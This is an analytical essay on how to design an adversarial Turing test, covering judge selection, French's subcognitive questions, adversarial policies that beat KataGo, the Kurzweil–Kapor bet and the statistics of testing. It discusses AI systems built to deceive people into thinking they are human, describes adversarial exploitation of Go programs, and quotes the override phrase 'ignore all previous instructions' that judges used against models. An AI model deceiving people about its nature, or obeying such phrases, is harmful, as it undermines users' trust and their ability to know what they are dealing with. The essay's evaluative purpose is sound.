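A much less philosophical reason to choose ordinary judges comes from Jones and Bergen's suggestion that the Turing test measures substitutability, meaning whether a machine can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. They connect this with Daniel Dennett's "counterfeit people", programs that pass for human in everyday life. Dennett compared these programs to counterfeit money and feared they would destroy the trust on which society depends.

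If we want to know how many people a machine can deceive, we should test it on people like those it will contact. Suppose a fraudster's chatbot contacts 100,000 people, and the 1% who edit machine-written text for a living recognize it as a machine at once. That leaves 99,000 possible victims. A panel made up entirely of such editors would correctly report that the chatbot fooled none of them, but that result would not warn us about the danger to everyone else.

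Something similar applies to jobs. Gonçalves describes the knitting frames of the nineteenth century, which made fabric more cheaply and quickly than craftsmen could. The machine-made fabric looked the same as handmade fabric to an ordinary observer. A master weaver might have seen the difference, but that wouldn't have saved anyone's job if customers couldn't see it or didn't care. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has warned of a "Turing trap", in which workers lose bargaining power as machines become better substitutes for them. Gonçalves blames the economic system rather than Turing's test, but both writers treat substitution as happening in a market, where experts are a small minority.

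This argument is convincing for deception, but it doesn't support using Turing's average judge. A judge in a three-party test knows that one witness is a machine and can compare it with a real person. Someone who gets a message from a stranger usually has neither advantage, and the man who argued with MGonz had neither. A test of everyday deception should therefore use unsuspecting judges who talk to one witness at a time, and tell them afterwards what they were talking to.

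Seeming human may not matter much when a machine does a job. A customer may happily let a machine book a flight while knowing it is a machine. A machine can also convince a patient that it is a doctor and still give bad advice that the patient may not recognise as bad. Whether ordinary people would accept a machine, whether it can do the work, and whether it thinks are three separate questions.

### The same bar for people and machines

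According to Proudfoot's article for IEEE Spectrum, the main message of Turing's 1952 broadcast is that everyday interaction is enough to decide whether someone can think. We don't cross-examine new neighbours or put their brains under a microscope, and we shouldn't set the bar "any higher, or any differently" for computers. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Was the Turing test always meaningless*, recalls Turing's dry remark that we treat one another as thinking beings only by "polite convention".

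I can't observe anyone's thoughts but my own. I accept that other people think because they talk sensibly. If a machine talks just as sensibly, I have the same evidence that it thinks, and it would be prejudice to demand more. On this argument, questioning by an expert interrogator is an extra test that we give only to machines.

But conversation isn't our only evidence that other people think. I know that I think, and that my neighbour was born as I was, has the same kind of brain and learned to talk in much the same way. I would believe my neighbour could think even if we had never spoken. Conversation adds little to the good reasons I already have for believing this, whereas it may be my only evidence about a program.

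The difference shows up even if we treat the evidence from both conversations the same way. Suppose an ordinary chat multiplies the odds that the other party thinks by 5/3, the figure for a weak judge in the earlier example. If I was 99.9% sure that my neighbour thinks, I am now 99.94% sure. If I gave the machine a 10% chance of thinking, I now give it 16%. I reach different conclusions because I started with different probabilities.

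Common origin can't be the whole answer, though. If a visitor from another planet learned English and chatted with us about its journey, most of us would soon accept that it could think, even though it shared no ancestors with us. One reason is that nobody would have designed the visitor to make us believe this, whereas a program's makers may have designed it to do so. If they selected the program because it seemed thoughtful in conversation, its seeming thoughtful is weaker evidence that it is. Similarly, a student who has seen the exam paper in advance can get full marks without knowing the subject, so it's fair for a teacher to set that student new questions.

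Gonçalves reads Turing as requiring that nobody built the machine specifically to pass the test, a condition that would answer the point about design. Without it, he says, the judge would be like a physicist who has to check for sabotage before every experiment. If organisers could enforce the condition, ordinary conversation would be better evidence about a machine. But it is hard to say whether a language model meets it. Gonçalves credits today's models with mastering language by learning from patterns of use instead of following hand-written rules. They did so by learning to predict what people write, though, so sounding like a person was part of the training from the start. A persona prompt written for a Turing test is a much clearer case of engineering a machine to pass.

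We also scrutinize people more closely when they have a reason to pretend. Employers check the references of a stranger who claims to be a surgeon, and barristers cross-examine witnesses who would gain by lying. In Turing's game, the machine's task is to pass for human, so a judge who questions it closely is treating it as we treat people in that position. The three-party test is also fair because the judge can ask the human witness the same hard questions.

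## Does an expert judge test intelligence or only find giveaways?

Asking both witnesses the same hard questions makes a test fair, but the judge may still catch the machine for a bad reason. Suppose an expert notices that one witness never misspells a word and concludes that it is the machine. The verdict may be correct, but good spelling is no evidence that a machine can't think. A sharper judge will notice more such differences. Some critics therefore argue that a strong judge makes the Turing test harder without making it a better test of intelligence.

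### Would you buy a cereal called Flugblogs?

The best-known version of this objection appears in the psychologist Robert French's *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). French accepts Turing's view that any machine able to pass the test would be intelligent, but he argues that a determined judge could identify any machine that hadn't lived a human life. The judge would ask what French calls subcognitive questions, which draw on the unconscious associations people build up through experience.

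One of French's examples uses invented words. The day before the test, the judge asks a group of people 50 to 100 questions, such as how plausible "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, on a scale from 0 to 10. He thinks "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a cereal because it calls to mind words like "ugly", "thug", "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" also contains "ugly", but it suggests "snugly" and "cuddly" too, which suits a teddy bear. The judge then asks both witnesses the same questions and decides that the one whose ratings are closer to the group's average is the human. Programmers can't prepare the answers because a judge could invent a practically unlimited number of words.

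Ordinary words work too. French suggests asking people to rate dry leaves as hiding places, or grand pianos as wheelbarrows. He also proposes a reaction-time test based on the finding that people recognise "butter" as a word more quickly if they have just seen "bread". To pass, a machine would need associations between thousands of concepts that are about as strong as ours.

Many of these associations depend on having a human body. French imagines a being just like us except that its eyes are on its knees. Crawling, riding a bicycle and wearing long trousers would be different for it, and the right questions would reveal this. Nobody would call it less intelligent because of where its eyes are. Turing hid the witnesses so that their bodies wouldn't count, but French's questions let the judge detect bodily differences anyway. In his 2000 article *Peeking behind the screen*, French calls the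 test "too hard and too anthropocentric" to measure machine intelligence in general.

French illustrates the problem with an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there agree to certify a machine as able to fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Their test correctly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jet planes and bats. More observant judges would make the test even stricter, until perhaps only seagulls from that island could pass.

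Today's language models have passed Turing tests with ordinary judges despite having no bodily experience. Those judges mostly made small talk, though, so their verdicts don't refute what French said about a determined judge. His claim that a machine would need to live as we do is more doubtful. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, argued that a program with no body could answer subcognitive questions using statistics from a very large collection of text. French disputed that the program worked. Modern models learn from text by people who have fallen off bicycles and hidden in leaves, and may pick up many of the same associations from it.

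French's scoring rule could favour the machine. Suppose people's ratings typically differ from the group average by two points, while those of a machine that has learned the average differ by only one. Over a hundred questions, the machine's ratings will almost always be closer to the average overall than the person's, so the judge will pick the machine as the human.

A judge might do better to look at how much the answers vary. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares language models' survey answers with people's. When a question about values was reworded, people gave the same answer about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models did so every time. If a judge asked ten such questions in two wordings each, a typical person would change at least one answer in about 80% of games, assuming that each change was independent of the others, and a perfectly consistent machine would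 change none. The judge could pick the witness who changed an answer, guess when neither did, and be right in about 90% of games. But the judge would be identifying the machine by its consistency, which is little evidence that it lacks intelligence.

### The artificial con artist

French mainly objects that the test is too hard, while Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), object to what it rewards. They pointed out that a machine in a three-party test has to make the human witness look like the machine. It must keep track of the impression it is making, lie about itself, and hide any talent that people lack. They mention a Loebner Prize winner that deliberately mistyped words, then backspaced and corrected them at human speed. They concluded that anyone trying to pass the test has to build an "artificial con artist".

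Hayes and Ford thought this was a poor goal for engineers, because computers are often useful precisely where they are unlike people. They compared disguising a machine's inhuman talents to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. Inventors copied birds for centuries, but according to Hayes and Ford they made rapid progress only after they stopped copying them and worked directly on problems such as lift and stability.

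The talents a machine has to hide have since become much greater. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. It also mentions a reported formalisation in Lean 4, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a stronger form of a famous problem in mathematics. If a judge asks a model capable of such work to add two five-digit numbers, the model's best move is still to pause and give a wrong answer, as in Turing's sample dialogue.

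### What would remove the tell?

One way to decide whether a giveaway is relevant to a machine's intelligence is to ask what the machine's makers would have to do to remove it.

| Tell | What would remove it |
|---|---|
| Replies arrive instantly | A delay |
| Spelling is perfect | A program that adds typos |
| Knows too much about Shakespeare | Pretending not to know |
| Opinions never vary | Some random variation |
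| Can't say what the judge's parrot is called | Using what the judge said earlier |
| Says a camel has three legs | Knowing more about animals |

The makers can fix the first four by disguising the machine, without making it more capable. To fix the last two properly, they have to give it an ability it lacked. A prepared answer about camels would hide one gap, but the judge could then ask about ants. A judge who wants to test the ability should therefore vary the question rather than rely on a single mistake.

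French's rating questions fall between testing intelligence and finding giveaways. It hardly matters whether a witness rates dry leaves 4 or 7 out of 10 as a hiding place. But if it can't work out that a child could hide under a big pile of them, it has missed something about leaves, children or hiding. The judge can check by asking the witness to explain its rating, and can accept a good reason even if no human would have thought of it.

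### Can the test be rescued?

The simplest defence is that failing the Turing test proves nothing. French's philosophers say the same about helicopters that fail their test of flight. This answers the charge that the test is unfair to machines, but it doesn't make the test more useful. If a strict judge can always find some difference, even the most capable machines will fail, and we will learn nothing about them from the test.

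The test also can't measure partial progress. Hayes and Ford point out that a man who seemed feminine in 90% of what he said would still almost always lose Turing's parlour game. French likewise wants a test that reflects degrees of intelligence, like those we recognize when we rank dogs above sparrows and sparrows above spiders.

Organisers can also try to filter out irrelevant giveaways. Turing's teleprinter removed the voice, and later experimenters delayed the machine's answers to hide its speed. French replies that nobody can filter out subcognitive questions without losing the interesting questions, because questions about analogies or categories depend on associations, as does Turing's own question about comparing someone to a winter's day. If only questions like "What is the capital of France?" remain, the test becomes trivial.

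He is probably right that no list of forbidden questions would work. But organisers could filter the judges' reasons instead, and count a verdict only if the machine failed to do something that mattered. This could change the results a great deal. In the games that Mitropolsky and colleagues ran, Claude missed most imitations once it couldn't ask about identity or rely on style. Under such a rule, though, the machine would no longer need to pass for a person, and the human witness would be there only to check that people can answer the questions.

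That suggests keeping the adversarial judge but no longer requiring the machine to pass as human. French (2012) argues in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* that the way forward is for computers to interact with people rather than imitate them. In an adversarial test of this kind, everyone knows which party is the machine, so it can answer instantly, spell perfectly and use its full mathematical ability while the judge looks for something it can't do.

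### Beating a Go program without being good at Go

The board game Go is a clear example because the rules determine the winner, whether or not a program plays like a human. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The strongest programs learn mostly by playing against themselves, and have been much better than any human for years.

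In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opposing program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opposing program had access to the output of KataGo's neural network for any position, but not to the network's weights. It learned only how to beat KataGo, and its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

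The team's first opponent won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Wang and colleagues blocked this narrow trick by stopping KataGo from passing when a pass could lose it the game. They then trained a new opponent, which found a more serious weakness. The new opponent got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won more than 97% of games even when KataGo searched enough positions to be far stronger than the best humans, and it still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

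The opponent that beat KataGo was a bad Go player. Human amateurs beat it easily, although KataGo could beat any of them. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents, even strong ones, had not revealed that it could lose this way. Human experts then learned the ring trick and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training, and newer versions defended well against the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested these versions against newly trained opponents. They also trained their own KataGo network through nine rounds of attack and defence. The table shows their results and a 27% figure from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work.

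| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Last attack from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

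The defences helped, especially when KataGo searched more positions, but none of them removed the weakness. Tseng and colleagues report that the new rings differed only subtly from the old ones, and that people find them all about equally easy to handle.

A commenter on the forum post *Go has been un-solved* offers a plausible explanation. To judge whether a group of stones is safe, a program has to count the empty points next to it. The commenter suggests that KataGo learned a shortcut that passes this information from stone to stone and gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of positions. If the stones form a ring, the information could travel all the way round and lead the program to a wrong answer. The commenter attributes this to a shortage of examples and the kind of network KataGo uses. Tseng and colleagues later trained a program with a different kind of network, and ring attacks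 beat it too, so the shortage of examples now looks more important.

In July 2026 KataGo played a three-game match against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points according to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin lost the first game badly but won the next two, according to the Korean report *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승* (이, 2026). Even with these advantages, Shin found normal play against KataGo very difficult.

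A month later the former champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat the top programs by playing like idiots. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said the trick was to make chaotic moves and let the program follow along until it collapsed. He claimed this could work even if the program started with a nine-stone advantage. His account fits the earlier experiments, in which knowing the weakness mattered far more than skill at Go.

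Other games show a similar pattern. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes card-game programs that were closely matched when they played each other. When each program played an opponent trained to beat it, their results differed by 28 percentage points, though the researchers trained only one such opponent per program.

### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

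No rule decides who has won a conversation, so an adversary needs another way to tell when the machine has failed. Kelly and colleagues at Google used questions that have clear answers and that most people find easy. They wrote new ones, inspired partly by failures that people had shared on social media, and kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Each question also had to be easy to explain and need no expert knowledge, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter is in each word of a neon sign.

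The finished exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models tested were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants, although they could solve every group of questions when given several tries. The single-try scores therefore didn't show how often the models failed questions they were able to answer.

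Part of this drop is arithmetic. A person who is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. So the lower score doesn't mean that the models are worse than the higher one suggests, but it is more useful for anyone who needs every answer to be right. Kelly and colleagues also chose the exam's questions because they had caused mistakes. They aren't a fair sample of everyday questions, and models probably do better on those.

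Choosing different questions can produce a far lower score. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave models visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. The best model it tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85, while three people averaged 96%. Newer models have since appeared, but people also keep looking for new weaknesses. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) reports that Google is offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that the leading models still fail.

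These exams avoid the con artist problem and measure degrees of success, as Hayes and Ford wanted. But they still partly depend on a human standard, because they include only questions that people find easy. An exam made up only of questions that are easy for a machine but that people get wrong would be equally one-sided.

### Does a weakness show a lack of intelligence?

Many of the weaknesses these exams expose have more to do with seeing than with thinking. In Humanity's First Exam, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. A blind mathematician couldn't count the coffee mugs either, and we wouldn't take that as a sign of low intelligence.

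Other visual mistakes are harder to excuse. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that people solve intuitively. Misreading what was visible accounted for 53% of the failures, and faulty logic for only 5%. Another 41% involved things the picture didn't show, such as earlier events or a person's motives. Inferring these takes an understanding of the world as well as good eyesight.

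Irrelevant information can also expose a weakness in reasoning. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on problems from a graduate economics exam. When the models didn't have to explain their answers, adding a red herring lowered their average accuracy from 55% to 44%. Their answers stayed about as consistent over repeated attempts, so a test of consistency alone would not have revealed the drop. A student who understands the economics should be able to ignore the red herring, although many students would be misled by it too.

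People also have stable weaknesses. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people simple everyday reasoning questions twice. Those who got a question wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong again, so inattention and guessing can't fully explain their mistakes. We conclude that these people reason badly about certain things, not that they can't reason. It seems fair to judge a machine the same way unless it fails almost everywhere we look.

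How much a weakness should count also depends on the purpose of the test. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested trained programs against more than 2,000 attackers and found that average scores favoured a program with catastrophic failures. It also warns that judging a program only by its worst result can be too cautious when little is at stake. A rare failure matters a great deal if the program controls a vehicle, but it may be weak evidence of the program's overall intelligence.

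KataGo's weakness is more revealing than most because it concerns a basic idea in Go, whether a group of stones is about to be captured. Amateurs easily learn to recognise a threatened ring and can explain the danger to a beginner. KataGo failed on slightly different rings even after training on many examples, which suggests it hadn't learned the general idea. It still plays far better than the amateurs in almost every other position.

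The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, since nobody can freeze a human champion and play practice games against the same copy until a winning trick turns up. If we could, we might find strange weaknesses in champions too. But a champion who lost a ring of stones this way would look out for rings in the next game. A frozen copy of KataGo doesn't change after a loss, so the same trick can beat it again.

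## What would a properly adversarial test require?

Unlike the programs that learned to beat KataGo, judges in Turing tests have usually had no practice against their opponent and only a few minutes to question it. Several people have proposed stricter tests, and the most detailed rules come from a bet.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

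*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which put a committee of three in charge. One member represents Kurzweil, one represents Kapor, and the third takes a middle position. The committee appoints three judges and three human witnesses, whom the judges must not know, even by reputation. Each judge interviews the machine and each of the three people by text, for two hours apiece. These interviews, eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all, make up one trial, and a session has at least three trials.

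At the end of a trial, each judge labels every witness human or machine, and also ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The machine passes only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges label it human.
2. Its median rank is equal to or higher than the median rank of at least two of the three people.

The median is the middle of the three judges' ranks. A machine ranked 2, 3 and 4 has a median of 3, so it passes the ranking part if at least two of the people have medians of 3 or lower.

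The ranking protects Kapor against trusting judges, who might label all four witnesses human but must still rank the machine among them. Kurzweil has no protection against suspicious judges. If two of them label every witness a machine, the machine fails, no matter how high they ranked it.

Even a perfect imitator would need luck to pass. Suppose the judges can't tell the machine from the people, so each in effect ranks the four at random. Counting all the possible rankings gives the machine a 9 in 16 chance, or 56%, of passing the ranking part. (The chance would be exactly half if medians never tied, but ties count in the machine's favour.) The machine would fail at least 44% of trials, and the rules don't specify how to combine the trials in a session. Its chance of passing the ranking part is 92% if one pass in three trials is enough, but 18% if it has to pass all three. The committee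 can decide how to combine them, but by then each side will know which method favours it.

The rules also don't require the judges to know anything about machines. Kurzweil remarks that Turing left open "the sophistication of the human judge and foils". The committee only has to use its best judgment, so it could appoint three people who had never used a chatbot.

### The long, informed, adversarial test

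The forecasting website Metaculus requires expertise for the test in its question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). The test is long if the machine communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. It is informed if every judge and human witness has an expert-level understanding of current AI and the ways it fails. It is adversarial if the judges do their best to unmask the machine and the human witnesses do their best to show that they are human.

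The pass mark is low for such a demanding test. At least half the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses, which means just one person if there are five. If each judge names one of the six witnesses as the machine, the machine passes as long as at least half the judges name a person. Judges who guessed at random would be right one time in six, so the machine can pass even if judges identify it three times as often as they would by guessing.

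If there is only one human witness, "20% of the witnesses" can only mean that person, and the machine has to win half its games. A test that meets this definition can therefore be easy or hard, depending on how many people the organisers recruit.

### A stricter test of a small model

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, tested some of these improvements on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. In their simple test, a judge chatted with one witness for two minutes and then said whether it was human or machine. The judges didn't know that the witness was always a machine. In the enhanced test, the judge had five minutes with a human and a machine side by side. Judges and human witnesses received separate instructions, a short quiz screened out people who hadn't read them, and the judge and human witness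 both earned a bonus if the judge was right.

The judges identified the machine in 68% of the simple tests and 93% of the enhanced ones. When the machine was instructed to imitate a person, with typos, sarcasm and changes of mind, the figures fell to 44% and 71%.

Rahimov and colleagues conclude that a model can pass a weak test and fail a robust one. That is probably true, but their figures don't measure the difference well. A judge who called every witness a machine would score 100% in the simple test and 50% in the enhanced one, so the two tests' scores aren't on the same scale. The enhanced test also changed the time, the number of witnesses, the pay and the instructions at once. Its 71% figure comes from 31 games and is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 53% to 84%.

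The model, Llama 3.2 1B, was also tiny. It has about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), compared with 405 billion for the LLaMa model in Jones and Bergen's study. Prolific workers were right in only 35% of their games against the larger model when it had a persona. The enhanced test may be better, but nobody has shown that it would catch a strong model.

### Choosing the judges and the human witnesses

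The Metaculus definition selects judges for what they know, but in the three-party games, people who said they knew more about language models were not consistently more accurate. It would be safer for the organisers to audition candidates in practice games against several different models and keep the most accurate. Some candidates would do well by luck, so the practice games shouldn't count towards the final result.

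The human witnesses matter almost as much. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 forum post, points out that the machine's task becomes considerably harder if the judges know the human witnesses. A judge could ask a colleague what they had for lunch together on Friday, which would expose any machine, however intelligent. The bet's rule that judges and witnesses must be strangers is therefore a good one. The bet also lets every witness, human or machine, invent a life story, so the machine is not disadvantaged by having no real past, and the judge has to test how a witness thinks instead of checking its biography.

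Human witnesses can ruin a test by not trying to seem human. According to Rahimov and colleagues, some players in the online game with 1.5 million participants answered as they thought a machine would. Doing this makes the machine look better. Expert witnesses also have the advantage of knowing which habits judges associate with machines. The forum post quotes Steve Worswick, creator of the prize-winning chatbot Mitsuku, on how to answer a question about the population of Norway. Giving the exact figure would make a witness seem like a machine, while "no idea" would seem more human.

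*Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?*, a draft protocol that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected, includes at least one panel of four people for every two panels of three people and a machine, as a check on the judges. The judges would know only that a panel could contain any number of machines from zero to four. If they accused someone just as often when no machine was present as when one was, their accusations would not be evidence of a machine. The separate labels in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet need this check too, but an ordinary three-party test doesn't.

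### Time, tools and pay

Two hours would help even a judge with no special skill. A judge who asks eight random questions every five minutes has a less than 8% chance of catching the machine that errs on 1% of questions in five minutes, but about an 85% chance in two hours. The real pace may be much slower, since the median judge in the Finnish games asked five questions in a game that lasted at least half an hour. Organisers should set a minimum number of exchanges as well as a minimum time. They should also limit the length of messages, because a player can pack any number of questions into a single turn, as Mitropolsky and colleagues note about their own test.

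The proposals disagree about whether participants may use tools. The bet defines a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, and gives "the use of an external computer" as an example of enhancement. This rule sensibly stops a human witness from copying answers from a chatbot, which would leave the judge comparing one machine with another. But it also seems to stop judges from using detection software, and a detector was right in 89% of Jones and Bergen's games. Rahimov and colleagues, by contrast, would let both witnesses use the internet and other AI systems. They also want witnesses to build websites, write software and interpret video, and they want the human witness to be an expert, such as a professional programmer.

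Organisers don't have to give judges and witnesses the same tools. They could bar the human witnesses from getting any help and let half the judges use a detector. If only the judges with the detector did well, the machine would differ from people in ways that conversation alone doesn't reveal.

Paying judges for correct verdicts is meant to stop them from drifting into small talk. Rahimov and colleagues offered 50 cents. A judge who guessed could expect 25 cents, and one who was right 71% of the time could expect about 35, so careful questioning was worth about ten cents more. A serious test would have to pay much more. If judges and human witnesses shared these larger payments, they could agree on a password beforehand, so the organisers would have to recruit them separately and pair them at random.

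Rahimov and colleagues also argue that if a machine wins more than half its games, the experiment must have gone wrong, since the judges could have done better by guessing at random. If the judges were careless, better pay might fix the problem. But a judge who believes that slang is a sign of a human has no reason to guess at random, however large the bonus.

### Practice with the machine

Judges learn that such a belief is wrong only if someone tells them the right answers. Neither the bet nor the Metaculus definition gives judges any practice with the machine they will face, but the machine's makers can practise on people for as long as they like. Jones and Bergen tested their persona prompt beforehand, so letting judges play a few dozen games with feedback would only give them a comparable chance to prepare.

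Mitropolsky and colleagues consider letting the imitator, the judge, or both practice by questioning a genuine copy of the imitator's target. The imitator could do this only before the game, but the judge could do it before the game or throughout it. They count up to six such arrangements and leave them for later work.

Judges who practise against the machine may just learn to recognise one character, such as the 19-year-old in the San Diego games. The makers should therefore leave the model unchanged after the practice games but give it a new character for the test. A judge who still catches it has learned something about the machine itself.

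### Filtering out tells

Some questions expose a machine without showing much about its intelligence. One of the most successful moves Jones and Bergen recorded was telling a witness to "ignore all previous instructions", a common trick for making a language model drop its character. A model that obeys reveals that it is a machine, but its makers may be able to train it to refuse. Still, someone who understood the game would never obey, so obeying is some evidence of a lack of understanding.

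The LessWrong draft has an AI system from a different developer rewrite every answer, human or machine, in the same style. The judges then see all the answers together after a fixed delay, for example 15 minutes for a short answer. This hides differences in typing speed, spelling and slang, but it also prevents most cross-examination. With a 15-minute delay, there is time for only eight questions in two hours. Three to five people write the questions in advance, so a judge who noticed a suspicious answer could not follow it up. The judges are educated members of the public who need no expertise in AI.

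A better test would keep the live conversation and filter only half the games, using software that rewrites each message as it arrives. If the judges did well in the unfiltered games and badly in the filtered ones, they were mostly finding tells. The software might also remove real evidence, such as by tidying up a muddled explanation, so the judges' low scores in the filtered games wouldn't prove that the machine had no other weakness.

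### How many games?

Suppose a judge is right in 60% of three-party games. How many games does it take to show that this isn't luck?

Someone who guesses in n games is right half the time on average, and the share of correct verdicts has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. By the usual standard, a score counts as better than chance if it is at least 1.96 standard deviations above a half, which means above 0.5 + 0.98/√n. The 60% judge's own score also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.49/√n. For this judge to have a four-in-five chance of clearing the bar, the bar must lie 0.84 of those standard deviations below 0.6:

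0.5 + 0.98/√n = 0.6 − 0.41/√n

This gives √n = 1.39/0.1 = 13.9, so n is about 194. The same method gives the other rows of the table. The last column assumes the judge spends two hours with each of the two witnesses.

| Judge's true accuracy | Games needed | Hours of judging |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 | 3,100 |
| 60% | about 194 | 780 |
| 70% | about 47 | 190 |
| 80% | about 20 | 80 |

At eight hours a day, a single 60% judge would need more than three months. Organisers could share the games among many judges, but that would measure the panel's average skill rather than any one person's. An 80% judge would need only two working weeks, which is a practical reason to spend money on finding good judges.

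Three trials of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet produce nine judges' verdicts on the machine. If these were ordinary three-party games, the judges would have to be right in at least eight of the nine to beat chance by the usual standard. Judges with 90% accuracy would reach that threshold 77% of the time, and judges with 60% accuracy only 7% of the time. Small tests are also unfair to good machines. According to the post on the Loebner silver prize, for which a program had to fool at least two of four judges, a perfect program would sometimes lose by chance. If each judge had an even chance of choosing it, it would lose 5 times in 16.

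A small test can also make passing too easy. Under the LessWrong draft, a machine passes if the judges don't accuse it significantly more often than they accuse people in the all-human panels. With fewer judges, a difference is less likely to be significant, so an organiser could help the machine by running a smaller test. To prevent this, the machine would pass only if the results ruled out, with 95% confidence, that the judges were right 60% of the time or more. A machine that nobody could distinguish from a person would need about 150 games to have a four-in-five chance of passing. About 200 games would therefore be enough both to catch a machine that judges identify correctly 60% of the time and to pass one that they can't distinguish from a person.

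### Nobody has run one yet

By early December 2026 nobody had reported a test with two-hour interviews, expert judges and expert human witnesses, or a session under the rules of the bet. The longest large test of recent models was Jones and Bergen's 15-minute study, which used lay judges. Rahimov and colleagues cite an earlier three-party test with no time limit, in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. But that model is old, and it did not face a panel of experts.

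The lack of a test is poor evidence that machines would fail one. Under the bet's rules, Kurzweil can call for a session at any time, but whoever calls for one before the final session in 2029 must pay for it. The Long Now Foundation can refuse to run more than two early sessions if they are too much trouble. Nobody is obliged to run the Metaculus test.

The latest available forecasts are more than a year old. On 30 October 2025, 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning the bet, according to the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). For the long, informed, adversarial test, the median forecast was 10 May 2029; on Metaculus in August 2025, it had been 10 March 2029. The middle half of the probability in the October forecast lay between 9 November 2026 and October 2033, so forecasters gave about a one-in-four chance that a machine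 would pass by 9 November 2026. No attempt had been reported by that date.

The two forecasts are consistent. A median of May 2029 implies only slightly more than an even chance that a machine will pass the Metaculus test by the end of that year, well below 85%. But the bet doesn't require expert judges, and its rules provide for a final session in 2029. Prediction market traders were less confident about the bet. In July 2025, they gave Kurzweil a 60% chance in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which pays out only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won.

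In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, one trader argued that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as well as the test demands, so Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules. Models have already posed as people for 15 minutes with only a persona prompt, which makes this claim less certain. Another trader thought Kurzweil or Kapor would most likely concede without a test.
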